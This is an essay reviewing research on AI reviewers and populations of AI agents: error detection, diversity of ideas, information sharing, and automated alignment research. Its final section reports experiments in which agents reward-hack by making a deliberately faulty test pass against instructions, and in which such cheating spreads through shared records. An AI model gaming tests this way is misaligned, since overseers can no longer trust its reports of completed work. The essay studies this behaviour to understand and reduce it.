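Human reviewers set a low standard for comparison. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on predatory publishing and peer review, describes an experiment in which researchers planted nine major errors in each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and they found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that reviewers in such trials usually find a quarter to a third of the errors.

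The best AI systems therefore catch more than twice the share of errors that an average human reviewer does, and the worst system in Litvak's test did about as well as the average person. These comparisons are rough because the two groups reviewed different papers, and subtle errors in one study may be harder to find than major ones in another. The first comparison also sets the best AI systems against the average human, not the best one.

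People miss omissions as well. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. A checklist appears to help. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial used an online tool to check nine points a report should cover. They judged 6.4 of the nine correctly on average, compared with 5.0 for the journals' usual review. A checklist makes the reviewer check for each item, which might also help AI critics find omissions that someone has thought to list.

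*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four trials of training for human reviewers, with 616 participants, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the estimate was imprecise. But a developer can change the instructions of every AI reviewer at once, and Zubeldia and colleagues' results suggest that changing the instructions can double the number of errors found.

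*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI reviewers more directly. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and well supported. On a combined score, GPT-5.2 got 60.0% and the best human reviewer of each paper got 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best humans, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the issues the AI reviewers raised were not raised by any human reviewer.

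But the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, even though the three AI models came from different companies. A journal that replaced three human reviewers with three AI models might get better individual reviews but examine fewer aspects of the paper. Reviews by copies of one model would probably overlap even more.

### Does a second model help?

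Song's main experiment tested whether a model from another company finds errors that a copy misses. It used the same 30 pieces of work, with their 150 planted errors, and ran 900 sessions covering ten kinds of review. Two reviews by new instances of the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors between them. When GPT-5.4 did one of the two reviews instead, they found 56.7%.

The second model may have helped because it had different blind spots or because it was a better reviewer. On the pieces for which Song had complete records, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations. A weaker model from a third company scored no better than the original model did alone.

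The two reviewers also tended to miss the same errors. The new instance found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, together they would have found about 96 (64%), but they found 85 (56.7%) and both missed the other 65.

The size of the benefit is uncertain for other reasons. The study is small and has one author, Song, who used a program to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and did not check its accuracy by hand. Song ran each kind of review three times, and the headline figures come from the most favourable pairings. Two same-model reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7% of the errors, depending on the pairing, and mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7%. The answer key was in Korean, but most of the same-model reviews in the run behind the headline figures were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors they found.

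The original model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%) but much lower on tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%). A different model can also raise mistaken objections. In 136 cases, an outside reviewer flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent, apparently because the reviewer's training had not covered it.

Sion and April got the opposite result with a model from a second company. GPT-5.5 caught 85.1% of the faults in their experiment, well below the new Claude instance's 95.4% and no better than the builder's own tests. They compared only one pair of models, so their experiment also can't separate a critic's skill from its difference from the builder. Neither experiment supports a general rule that outside models are better critics.

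### Panels that approve the same flaws

Critics usually work in groups and over several rounds, which can make their shared errors harder to see. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had one agent write programs and four others review them for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. In each of five rounds, the reviewers scored each program and suggested improvements, and the first agent revised it.

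Review reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But among the programs that the panel approved, some flaws became more common from round to round. One let an attacker redirect users to any website, and another let an attacker insert false entries into a program's logs. Panels of several different models also approved programs with these flaws.

Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the writing agent repeatedly reintroducing the flaws while the reviewers' scores converged, drifted upwards and then hardly moved. As a result, the panel kept approving code that had become less safe. Rerunning the system with different random choices did not help, and neither did mixing three different models in the roles of writer and reviewer. A user who looked only at the total number of flaws would see an improvement, even though the panel had approved a growing share of the flaws that remained.

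### When checking is everyone's job

Agents working together can also miss an error that each would have found alone. Psychologists call the human version of this diffusion of responsibility, when people are less likely to act on a problem because others could act instead. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in teams of copies of one Claude model.

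In the main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were asked to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

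Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Another model read the transcripts to find out why. Teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. Once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three differences, the gap fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

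Ordinary review did not reliably close the gap, whether it was done by dedicated reviewers, fellow programmers, or the manager, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined this safety lead with a document the manager wrote at the start to set out what safety required.

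The same combination worked best on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. However, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task (3 points), and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. Only Claude models were tested, so teams of other models may behave differently.

The fifty critics in the imagined project could fail in the same way. Each might check its assigned report carefully, while none asks whether the ninety reports together support the conclusion that the new model behaves well in real use. Assigning that question to one instance, with the authority to order new experiments, would make this failure less likely. But if that instance is another copy, it may overlook the same problems as the critics.

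## Do instances with the same training pursue enough different ideas?

Voters and critics can only assess ideas that somebody has proposed. If all four hundred instances in the imagined project study the new model by building simulated offices, checking their work will not produce the evidence that a different kind of study would have.

### Why a community needs unpopular approaches

In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had what looked like rigorous proof that continents could not drift, because the forces required seemed impossibly large. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory of continental drift, and geologists later accepted that continents move. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues from such cases that a community can benefit when some members pursue a theory that everyone, including them, has reason to rank below its rival.

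Kitcher's main example is a race to find the structure of an important molecule. Chemists can take X-ray photographs and use them to rule out possible structures, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method is more likely to succeed, so every chemist uses it, and if it fails, no one finds the structure.

Extra workers raise a method's chance of success, but each one usually adds less than the last. One of Kitcher's formulas for this is

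p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where n is the number of people using the method, p is its chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra workers. Suppose there are ten chemists, p is 60% for X-rays and 30% for guessing, and k is 0.3 for both. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances can be added together.

| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists guessing | Chance that someone finds the structure |
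|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57% |
| 8 | 2 | 68% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 70% |

The tenth chemist to use X-rays raises the group's chance of success by only one percentage point, while the first to try guessing raises it by almost eight. The group does best with six chemists using X-rays and four guessing. But if each chemist chooses the more promising method, all ten will use X-rays, and the group's chance of success will be 57%.

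Chemists who want a prize do better. If all ten use X-rays and each is equally likely to make the discovery, each has a 5.7% chance of the prize. A chemist who switches to guessing has a 7.8% chance. Chemists gain by switching until eight use X-rays and two guess, which raises the group's chance of making the discovery to 68%. Kitcher concludes that ambition can bring a community close to the best division of labour even if nobody is thinking about the community.

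Some methods achieve little until several people work on them. A lone chemist who switches to one gains nothing, so even chemists seeking a prize may all keep their current method. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director can solve this problem by moving a whole team at once. Sometimes, though, everyone should use the same method. If guessing could succeed at most 2% of the time, all ten chemists should use X-rays.

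The model simplifies by assuming that researchers know each method's chances and how many colleagues are using it. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of work with Ryan Muldoon, the philosopher Michael Weisberg argues that slightly weakening two of its key assumptions changes how the model behaves. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) raises the further problem that evidence for a theory tends to grow as people work on it. A community can then lock itself into an inferior theory because the alternatives never received enough work to look good.

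Kitcher imagines a ruler who can assign every scientist to a method. A developer can do the same with its AI instances, so they don't need prizes to divide their labour. But the developer can assign only approaches that someone has thought of, and if it asks the instances for ideas, all the suggestions come from the same set of weights.

### Nine copies, with and without directions

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in alignment research called weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

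The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. In the main task, the student learned to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on the correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. Each copy worked in an isolated computing environment, chose its own experiments, and shared findings and code with the others.

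The score of 0.97 overstates how useful the methods are. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods that happened to suit the test data, and some of them cheated. When the researchers applied the best method to mathematics problems, it still scored 0.94, but it scored 0.47 on coding problems. The second method they tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it made no significant difference.

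Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine copies a different, deliberately vague direction. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to consider giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine, which received no directions, soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this team scored almost three times the human baseline, which puts its score below 0.7.

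To measure the narrowing, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the result:

H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. The entropy H is 0 bits if every agent works on the same family and about 3.5 bits if they are spread evenly over all eleven. In the team without directions, entropy fell quickly as agents converged on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Giving agents different starting directions prevented this.

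More detailed guidance was less useful. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and the pool was again skewed towards self-training. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not eliminate it. Many of the ideas also sounded good but failed in practice, and agents wasted time on them when they would otherwise have changed direction after the first bad results.

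Several successful methods came from directions that the researchers had expected to fail, which is the kind of benefit Kitcher's argument predicts. But the study compared only two teams of nine, so luck could explain some of the gap between them. The team that narrowed to a few ideas still beat the two researchers easily, though it worked far more hours than they did.

### Convergence that did little harm

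In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger study with a different result, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to train faults out of small models. The ten faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Other agents first surveyed the published research for each team. The teams then tried to raise a model's scores on three to five safety tests without damaging its general abilities.

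Across 1,601 proposed methods, the teams converged on whichever technique dominated the literature for the fault they were working on. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a paper from 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On two of the faults, though, the teams switched from training the model to imitate good answers to using preference optimisation when it began to score better.

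Despite this convergence, the agents' leading method for each of the ten faults improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took them 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because each of their results was the best of about 150 attempts, while the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

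How widely the teams explored did not correlate with how well they did. Chen and colleagues also ran 30 teams that each started from a human idea and 30 that chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally.

They then tested diverse starting points directly, with 21 teams trying to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea shared by all five members, and seven received a different idea for each member. The teams with five ideas started out more varied, with an entropy of 1.9 bits out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for the teams sharing one idea. But this difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, by less than the margin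 of error.

### Why the results differ

Diversity did not last in the August experiment, so the experiment can't show that lasting diversity is useless. Each agent had to start by implementing one specific human method, but could drop it after a fair trial. In April, an agent told only to use interpretability tools could abandon one idea after another without leaving its area. That may be why the vague directions kept the April agents working in different areas, while the specific directions in August soon stopped doing so.

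The problems also differed. In April, the published methods that the researchers tuned scored 0.23 or less, so there was a lot to gain by trying other approaches. In August, the dominant technique for each fault may already have been a good choice, and in Kitcher's model everyone should use the same method if it is far enough ahead of the others. Each August method could also train for only about 30 minutes on one processor, which made some alternatives impractical, notably reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

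The August teams also began with a survey of earlier work, while the April agents received code for several existing methods but no survey. The survey could have given the August teams enough alternatives to make human directions unnecessary, but it could also have pointed them all towards the best-known technique.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured diversity. Both sorted methods into families, and two methods in one family can differ considerably. In the August sycophancy run, for example, 74% of the methods also adjusted the model's internal activity directly, which a label based on the main training technique doesn't reveal.

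The August result on human directions comes from many more runs, so it is less likely to be a fluke. The August finding about breadth is weaker evidence. Teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, when they explored slightly more widely than later. That could mean exploration produced most of the gains, or only that the first improvements are the easiest to find.

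Methods with similar scores can also have different faults. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues let agents test a method only if another model judged it surprising enough. On a 100-point scale, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. Scores on the main tests were as good as before or better. An automated auditor then tried to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations. The unusual method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the one for sycophancy was less safe.

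With one run for each fault, these differences may not replicate, but they suggest why a community might want variety even when it doesn't raise the score. If 98% of a team's methods use the same technique, they probably share any weakness that the tests don't measure, and the team has few other methods that could expose it.

### Copies that settle and stay

Copies of a model with the same weights can still arrive at different solutions. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) ran eight identical agents separately on a programming contest problem. The agents settled into five groups of similar solutions, and their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. After that, they mostly refined their existing solutions, and giving the weaker agents much more computing time did not close the gap in scores.

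The copies had therefore drifted apart by chance, and each one's history seems to have kept it where it was. Cai and colleagues tested this by periodically clearing an agent's conversation while keeping its files, starting four new continuations, and carrying on with the best. On 13 tasks, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, this method averaged 0.78. With the same computing budget, one long run averaged 0.47 and the best of four shorter runs averaged 0.54.

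Both parts of the method helped on the 11 tasks used to test them separately. A single run averaged 0.45. Clearing the conversation raised this to 0.55, starting several continuations raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. The weights never changed, so some of the narrowness must come from the context, which an operator can change. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar benefit from periodically discarding agents' histories, with improvements of up to 39% over a single agent and 15% over parallel ones.

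Agents can also be poor judges of their own originality. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes agents that began with varied ideas but ended up exhaustively adjusting settings. One of them, Claude Code, repeatedly treated a standard learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough. An operator who asks a population whether it has explored widely may therefore get a misleading answer.

Wider exploration is not always better. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), agents that built on their earlier results produced less varied solutions than parallel attempts did, but some version of this approach generally scored higher. In *FML-bench* (2025), when different agent programs ran the same model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. When the program stayed the same and the model changed, breadth was not decisive, and the model's other abilities also mattered.

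### Ten models, three or four hypotheses

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer could get more ideas by adding models from other companies. It used 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model proposed ten new hypotheses to extend each of 102 papers, 50 on materials science and 52 on biology.

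The researchers converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored the similarity between lists, with 1 indicating an identical meaning. In materials science, two hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for hypotheses from different companies' models. In biology, the averages were 0.76 and 0.69. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones in materials science and 2.6 in biology. Ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to 3.6 distinct ones in materials science and 3.1 in biology.

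Bisht and colleagues suspect that post-training is partly responsible, because it rewards answers that human raters find familiar and agreeable. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it, since they didn't compare the models with versions without post-training. Models also learn from much of the same scientific literature, which could have the same effect.

The experiment had no human comparison either, and ten scientists who read the same paper might also suggest many of the same next steps. All the hypotheses about a paper concern the same subject, which makes them look similar on this measure. The results do show that using models from different companies adds little variety when every model receives the same paper and request.

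### 150 analysts and one dataset

AI analysts can still reach conflicting answers from the same data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for an American stock market fund. Each agent, working alone, estimated how six features of the market had changed. The experiment followed an earlier one in which 164 teams of human researchers disagreed widely about similar questions.

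The agents disagreed too, mostly because they made different but defensible choices. Some measured trading volume in dollars and found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, while others counted shares and found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both can be correct, because the price of a share rose. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates of volume.

Agents running different models tended to choose different methods. To measure how efficient the market was, 87 of the 100 agents running Sonnet 4.6 tested whether one price change predicted the next, while all 50 agents running Opus 4.6 compared price variation over shorter and longer periods. When Gao and Xiao repeated the experiment with 35 agents from OpenAI, 34 measured trading volume by counting shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents.

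Although the agents disagreed, they considered fewer options than people had. All 150 fitted a straight trend line to the data, whereas 58% of teams in the human study had calculated relative changes instead. The agents may have chosen trend lines partly because the instructions specified an average yearly change, which suggests a trend line.

Copies of a model therefore seem to vary when the model has learned several standard ways to do something and doesn't strongly favour any of them. Running many copies can then show that a conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice. It can't show the effect of a choice that none of the copies considers, but a reader who sees 150 separate analyses may assume that they cover all the reasonable choices.

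### Can prompts replace different training and lives?

Asking each instance for one idea is simple, but it may be among the worst ways to get varied ideas from a population. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ways of getting product ideas from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Ideas were much less varied when each came from a separate session, probably because the model had no record of earlier ideas to avoid. Giving the model different personas and design constraints made the ideas significantly more varied. People working without AI still produced the most varied ideas, and the next most varied came from having a person choose the problem and the model solve it.

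*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) also found that more varied personas increased the range of research ideas, as did larger groups and longer discussions, though GPT-4 was the only judge of the quality of the ideas. But *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that ideas from language models cluster in a few areas. It suggests that the cause may lie in the models themselves, in which case adding agents would not solve the problem.

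An operator can also ask a model directly for the full range of options. Gao and Xiao found that a large population mostly rediscovered the same choices, so in later work they had a single agent list every reasonable way to analyse a published study. It produced between 138 and 266 options for each of ten studies, and a separate agent removed the invalid ones. This is a cheaper way to collect the options a model can already generate, but the list still omits any others.

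Training can widen that range. According to *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), extra training led a small model to spread its proposals more evenly over seven types of research, equivalent to using about 1.4 more types. But every copy of the trained model would have the same broader habits, so the training makes each instance more versatile without making it different from the others.

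Human scientists differ partly because they have seen different things fail. Bisht and colleagues point out that published papers leave out much of what laboratories know, such as which procedures are unreliable and which materials several groups have given up on. Prompting a model trained on those papers to act as an experienced chemist doesn't give it this knowledge.

But a prompt can contain new information as well as a role. Wen and colleagues note that their agents automatically record every failed attempt, whereas human researchers seldom publish theirs. An operator could give each instance a different part of such a record, so that instances differ in knowledge as well as approach. They might still converge quickly, given how soon the August teams abandoned the variety in their five human ideas.

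The operator may therefore have to keep renewing the differences between instances and choose some of those differences personally. In the imagined project, a person could assign some instances to study records of real use and others to examine the new model's internal activity, and keep them on those tasks even when the simulated offices seem to give faster results.

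## What happens when every instance sees what the others are doing?

Instances with different assignments may soon start working alike if they all read the same record. In the imagined project, an early report that simulated offices work well could lead other instances to abandon their own methods before testing them fairly. An operator could prevent this by sharing less, but then an instance might spend days on an idea that another has already refuted. Philosophers of science studied this trade-off in models of human communities before anyone could test it on AI agents.

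### Two treatments and a run of bad luck

The philosopher Kevin Zollman published the best-known of these models in 2007. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains it with the example of doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors all know that the old drug works half the time. The new drug works slightly more often, but they know only that its success rate is either a little above one half or the same amount below it.

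Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. Every round then has three steps:

1. Doctors who are more than 50% confident in the new drug give it to all their patients, and the others use the old one.
2. Each doctor sees their own results and those of the doctors they are connected to.
3. Each doctor revises their confidence by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

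If the two possible success rates are 51% and 49%, the third step works out as

new odds = old odds × (0.51 / 0.49)^(s − f)

Here s and f are the numbers of successes and failures the doctor has just seen with the new drug, and the odds are the probability that the new drug is better divided by the probability that it is worse. Results from the old drug don't change these odds, because everyone already knows how well it works. If every doctor goes back to the old drug, the group stops learning and keeps the worse treatment for good.

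Suppose two doctors are each 60% confident in the new drug and all the others prefer the old one. Each of the two treats 100 patients with the new drug. One is unlucky and has 42 successes, while the other has 52. If all the doctors see each other's results, both learn of 94 successes and 106 failures. Their confidence falls to 48%, and nobody uses the new drug again. If neither sees the other's results, the unlucky doctor's confidence falls to 44%, but the other's rises to 64%, so that doctor keeps using the new drug and produces results that may later persuade the others.

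Zollman compared complete networks, in which every doctor sees all the results, with sparser ones such as cycles, in which each doctor sees only two neighbours' results. Complete networks agreed sooner, but cycles settled on the better drug more often. Philosophers call this the Zollman effect.

### Where the effect disappears

Zollman's 2007 simulations had at most ten doctors, and the new drug worked 50.1% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues tested a much wider range of settings. With ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the cycle's advantage was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time and vanished at 52.5%.

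The effect was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 doctors and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network found the better drug in 99.12% of runs and the cycle found it in every run. But the complete network took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977 for the cycle.

Limiting communication therefore helps only when the options are very similar, the researchers are few or the samples are small. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to withhold data just when data is scarce. They suggest instead that a community demand more evidence before it drops a theory, or that some members keep investigating the less popular option. Everyone would still see all the results. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a recent survey of the field, Zollman (2025) agrees that variety matters little when problems are easy, and that preserving it slows agreement.

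This suggests that four hundred instances could safely share everything, but large groups in Zollman's model are reliable because every doctor treats a new random sample of patients. Instances that all use the same simulated office mostly learn more about that office. If the new model can tell the simulated office from a real one, extra runs won't correct the mistake, however the instances communicate. Some safety questions also resemble Zollman's hard cases, because a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations leaves even a large population with few examples to learn from.

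### Sharing conclusions instead of data

The doctors in the model see one another's raw results, whereas an instance that reads short reports sees mostly conclusions. Zollman's survey uses a bag of red and blue marbles to show why seeing mostly conclusions is riskier. People take turns drawing three marbles in private, then announce which colour they think is more common in the bag. After hearing three people say "red", the fourth person draws two blue marbles and one red.

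The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which matches or outweighs the fourth person's evidence. The second announcement adds a little more. The third adds almost nothing, because that person would have said "red" after almost any draw. The fourth person says "red" too, and so does everyone afterwards. A hundred matching announcements can therefore rest on the first two people's draws, although everyone reasoned correctly. Economists call this an information cascade. Groups in laboratory experiments also fall into cascades, although some people trust their own draw and so give later players new information.

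If each instance in the imagined project reads the existing reports before writing its own, ninety reports could contain little more evidence than the first few, even if the instances share no blind spot. Törnberg proposes that reviewers record their judgements before seeing anyone else's, which prevents a cascade but still lets them read the other judgements afterwards.

### Tests with language models

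*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeats a 2012 human experiment with AI agents in place of people. Sixteen players search a grid for the highest point of a hidden landscape. In each of 15 rounds, they see the past choices and scores of three neighbours. In the original experiment, people did better in networks that spread information quickly, even on complex landscapes where an earlier simulation had predicted the opposite.

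The agents were copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and at first the choice of network made no clear difference. Of their 7,680 first choices, 7,677 were at the exact centre of the grid. When He and colleagues added one sentence telling the agents to start at random, the average score rose by 9.4 points out of 100, more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. With random starts, the quicker networks did slightly better, as they had with people.

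The agents also imitated their neighbours more than people did. Between 77% and 86% of their choices were close to a neighbour's previous one, compared with 54% for people. By the last round, the agents' choices were two or three squares apart on average, while people's were about ten apart. Copying isn't harmful in itself, since conventional search programs copied about 75% of the time and found the peak more often. The programs that copied most also scored highest, but this link was weak among the agents. He and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of puzzle.

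A second experiment had models look for a formula that fits a set of measurements, a task closer to research. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, gave teams of five copies of a small model ten attempts per copy at each of 100 problems. In some teams the copies worked in isolation, and in others every copy saw all the latest proposals. The best formulas from the two kinds of team were about equally good, although the results don't rule out a modest difference either way.

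Sharing did narrow the search. In 46 of the 100 problems, at least 80% of the sharing team's answers had the same basic form, which never happened with the isolated copies. When Shi and colleagues compared only the last round of proposals, the sharing teams did worse on average. They seem to have found good formulas earlier and then moved away from them, so an operator who read only their latest answers would have missed better ones.

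Teams arranged in a ring did worst, although each copy saw only one other copy's proposals. The copies took turns, so one formula could pass around the whole ring, and a team typically produced only two distinct formulas per problem. In Zollman's model, a ring like this protects variety. The difference suggests that the timing of messages can matter as much as who receives them. The small model was also poor at the task. Even the best arrangement, ten isolated copies, beat a trivial constant guess on only 38 problems.

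Neither experiment found the Zollman effect itself, and other work suggests that the network may not matter much. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* found that the network had little effect on the consensus in 1,280 simulated discussions of medical statements. Agents can also agree without any evidence. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes an experiment in which agents saw only a stream of one another's simple choices. Groups of 1,000 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached a consensus, and more capable models could generally do so in larger groups than less capable ones.

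### When sharing pays

Sharing helps most when one agent's result can spare the others work. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens. If agents are guessing a password, a wrong guess reveals nothing about the remaining ones, so sharing only keeps agents from repeating each other's guesses. But if every hypothesis combines several assumptions, refuting one assumption eliminates every hypothesis that contains it.

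In their model, agents refine their hypotheses each round by adding details, so that each wrong hypothesis branches into b new ones. Every agent hears from d others, and each result it hears has a probability q of eliminating a given wrong hypothesis. If each agent runs one test per round, the number of wrong hypotheses changes each round by a factor of roughly

b(1 − q)^d

If b is 2 and q is 10%, wrong hypotheses multiply when each agent hears from six others (a factor of 1.06) and die out when it hears from seven (0.96). Simple rule-following programs behaved much as the theory predicted. Language models matched it only partly, because some failed to pass on their results and others went along with the group.

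Most of the ninety reports in the imagined project assume that the new model doesn't recognise the simulated office. A single demonstration that it does would undermine them, but only if the instances writing them heard about it. In their August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, Chen and colleagues found that a team of five agents scored 23.3% with a forum for sharing results and 17.1% without it, but they ran each version only once.

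An operator who wants instances to work in isolation may have to enforce it. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave groups of five agents a message board without telling them to use it, and the models that did best at the task when working alone tended to post the most.

### How cheating spreads

A shared record can spread bad conduct as well as findings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

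Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which demanded a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Most of the agents ran gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, which produced these results in several of the experiments:

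| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which nearly always rejected it | 34% (59 of 172) |
| Code from six neighbours in a network of 256, none of them cheating | 2% |
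| The same, with at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

The result most relevant to self-correction comes from the AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and about a third of the agents that could see it cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a method. Rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method, and honest code never passes this task. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

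In the networks, Vaid planted one cheater among 256 agents and left all the code unlabelled. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The comparison between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbours. Some agents also cheated before any of their neighbours had.

Not every model copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Copying therefore seems to depend on the model and the setting. The choice of model matters especially in a population of copies, because nearly all the instances may respond the same way.

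Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. When honest agents planted in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the planted agents stayed silent. In smaller teams with unlabelled code, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But warnings were much less effective once the cheat was officially approved. After the same warning, 82% of agents copied an approved cheat, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one.

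The habit of cheating mostly ended with the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39% of problems if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent had not. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on their second problem. The weights were the same throughout, so an operator can remove much of the problem by starting new instances and withholding the old record.

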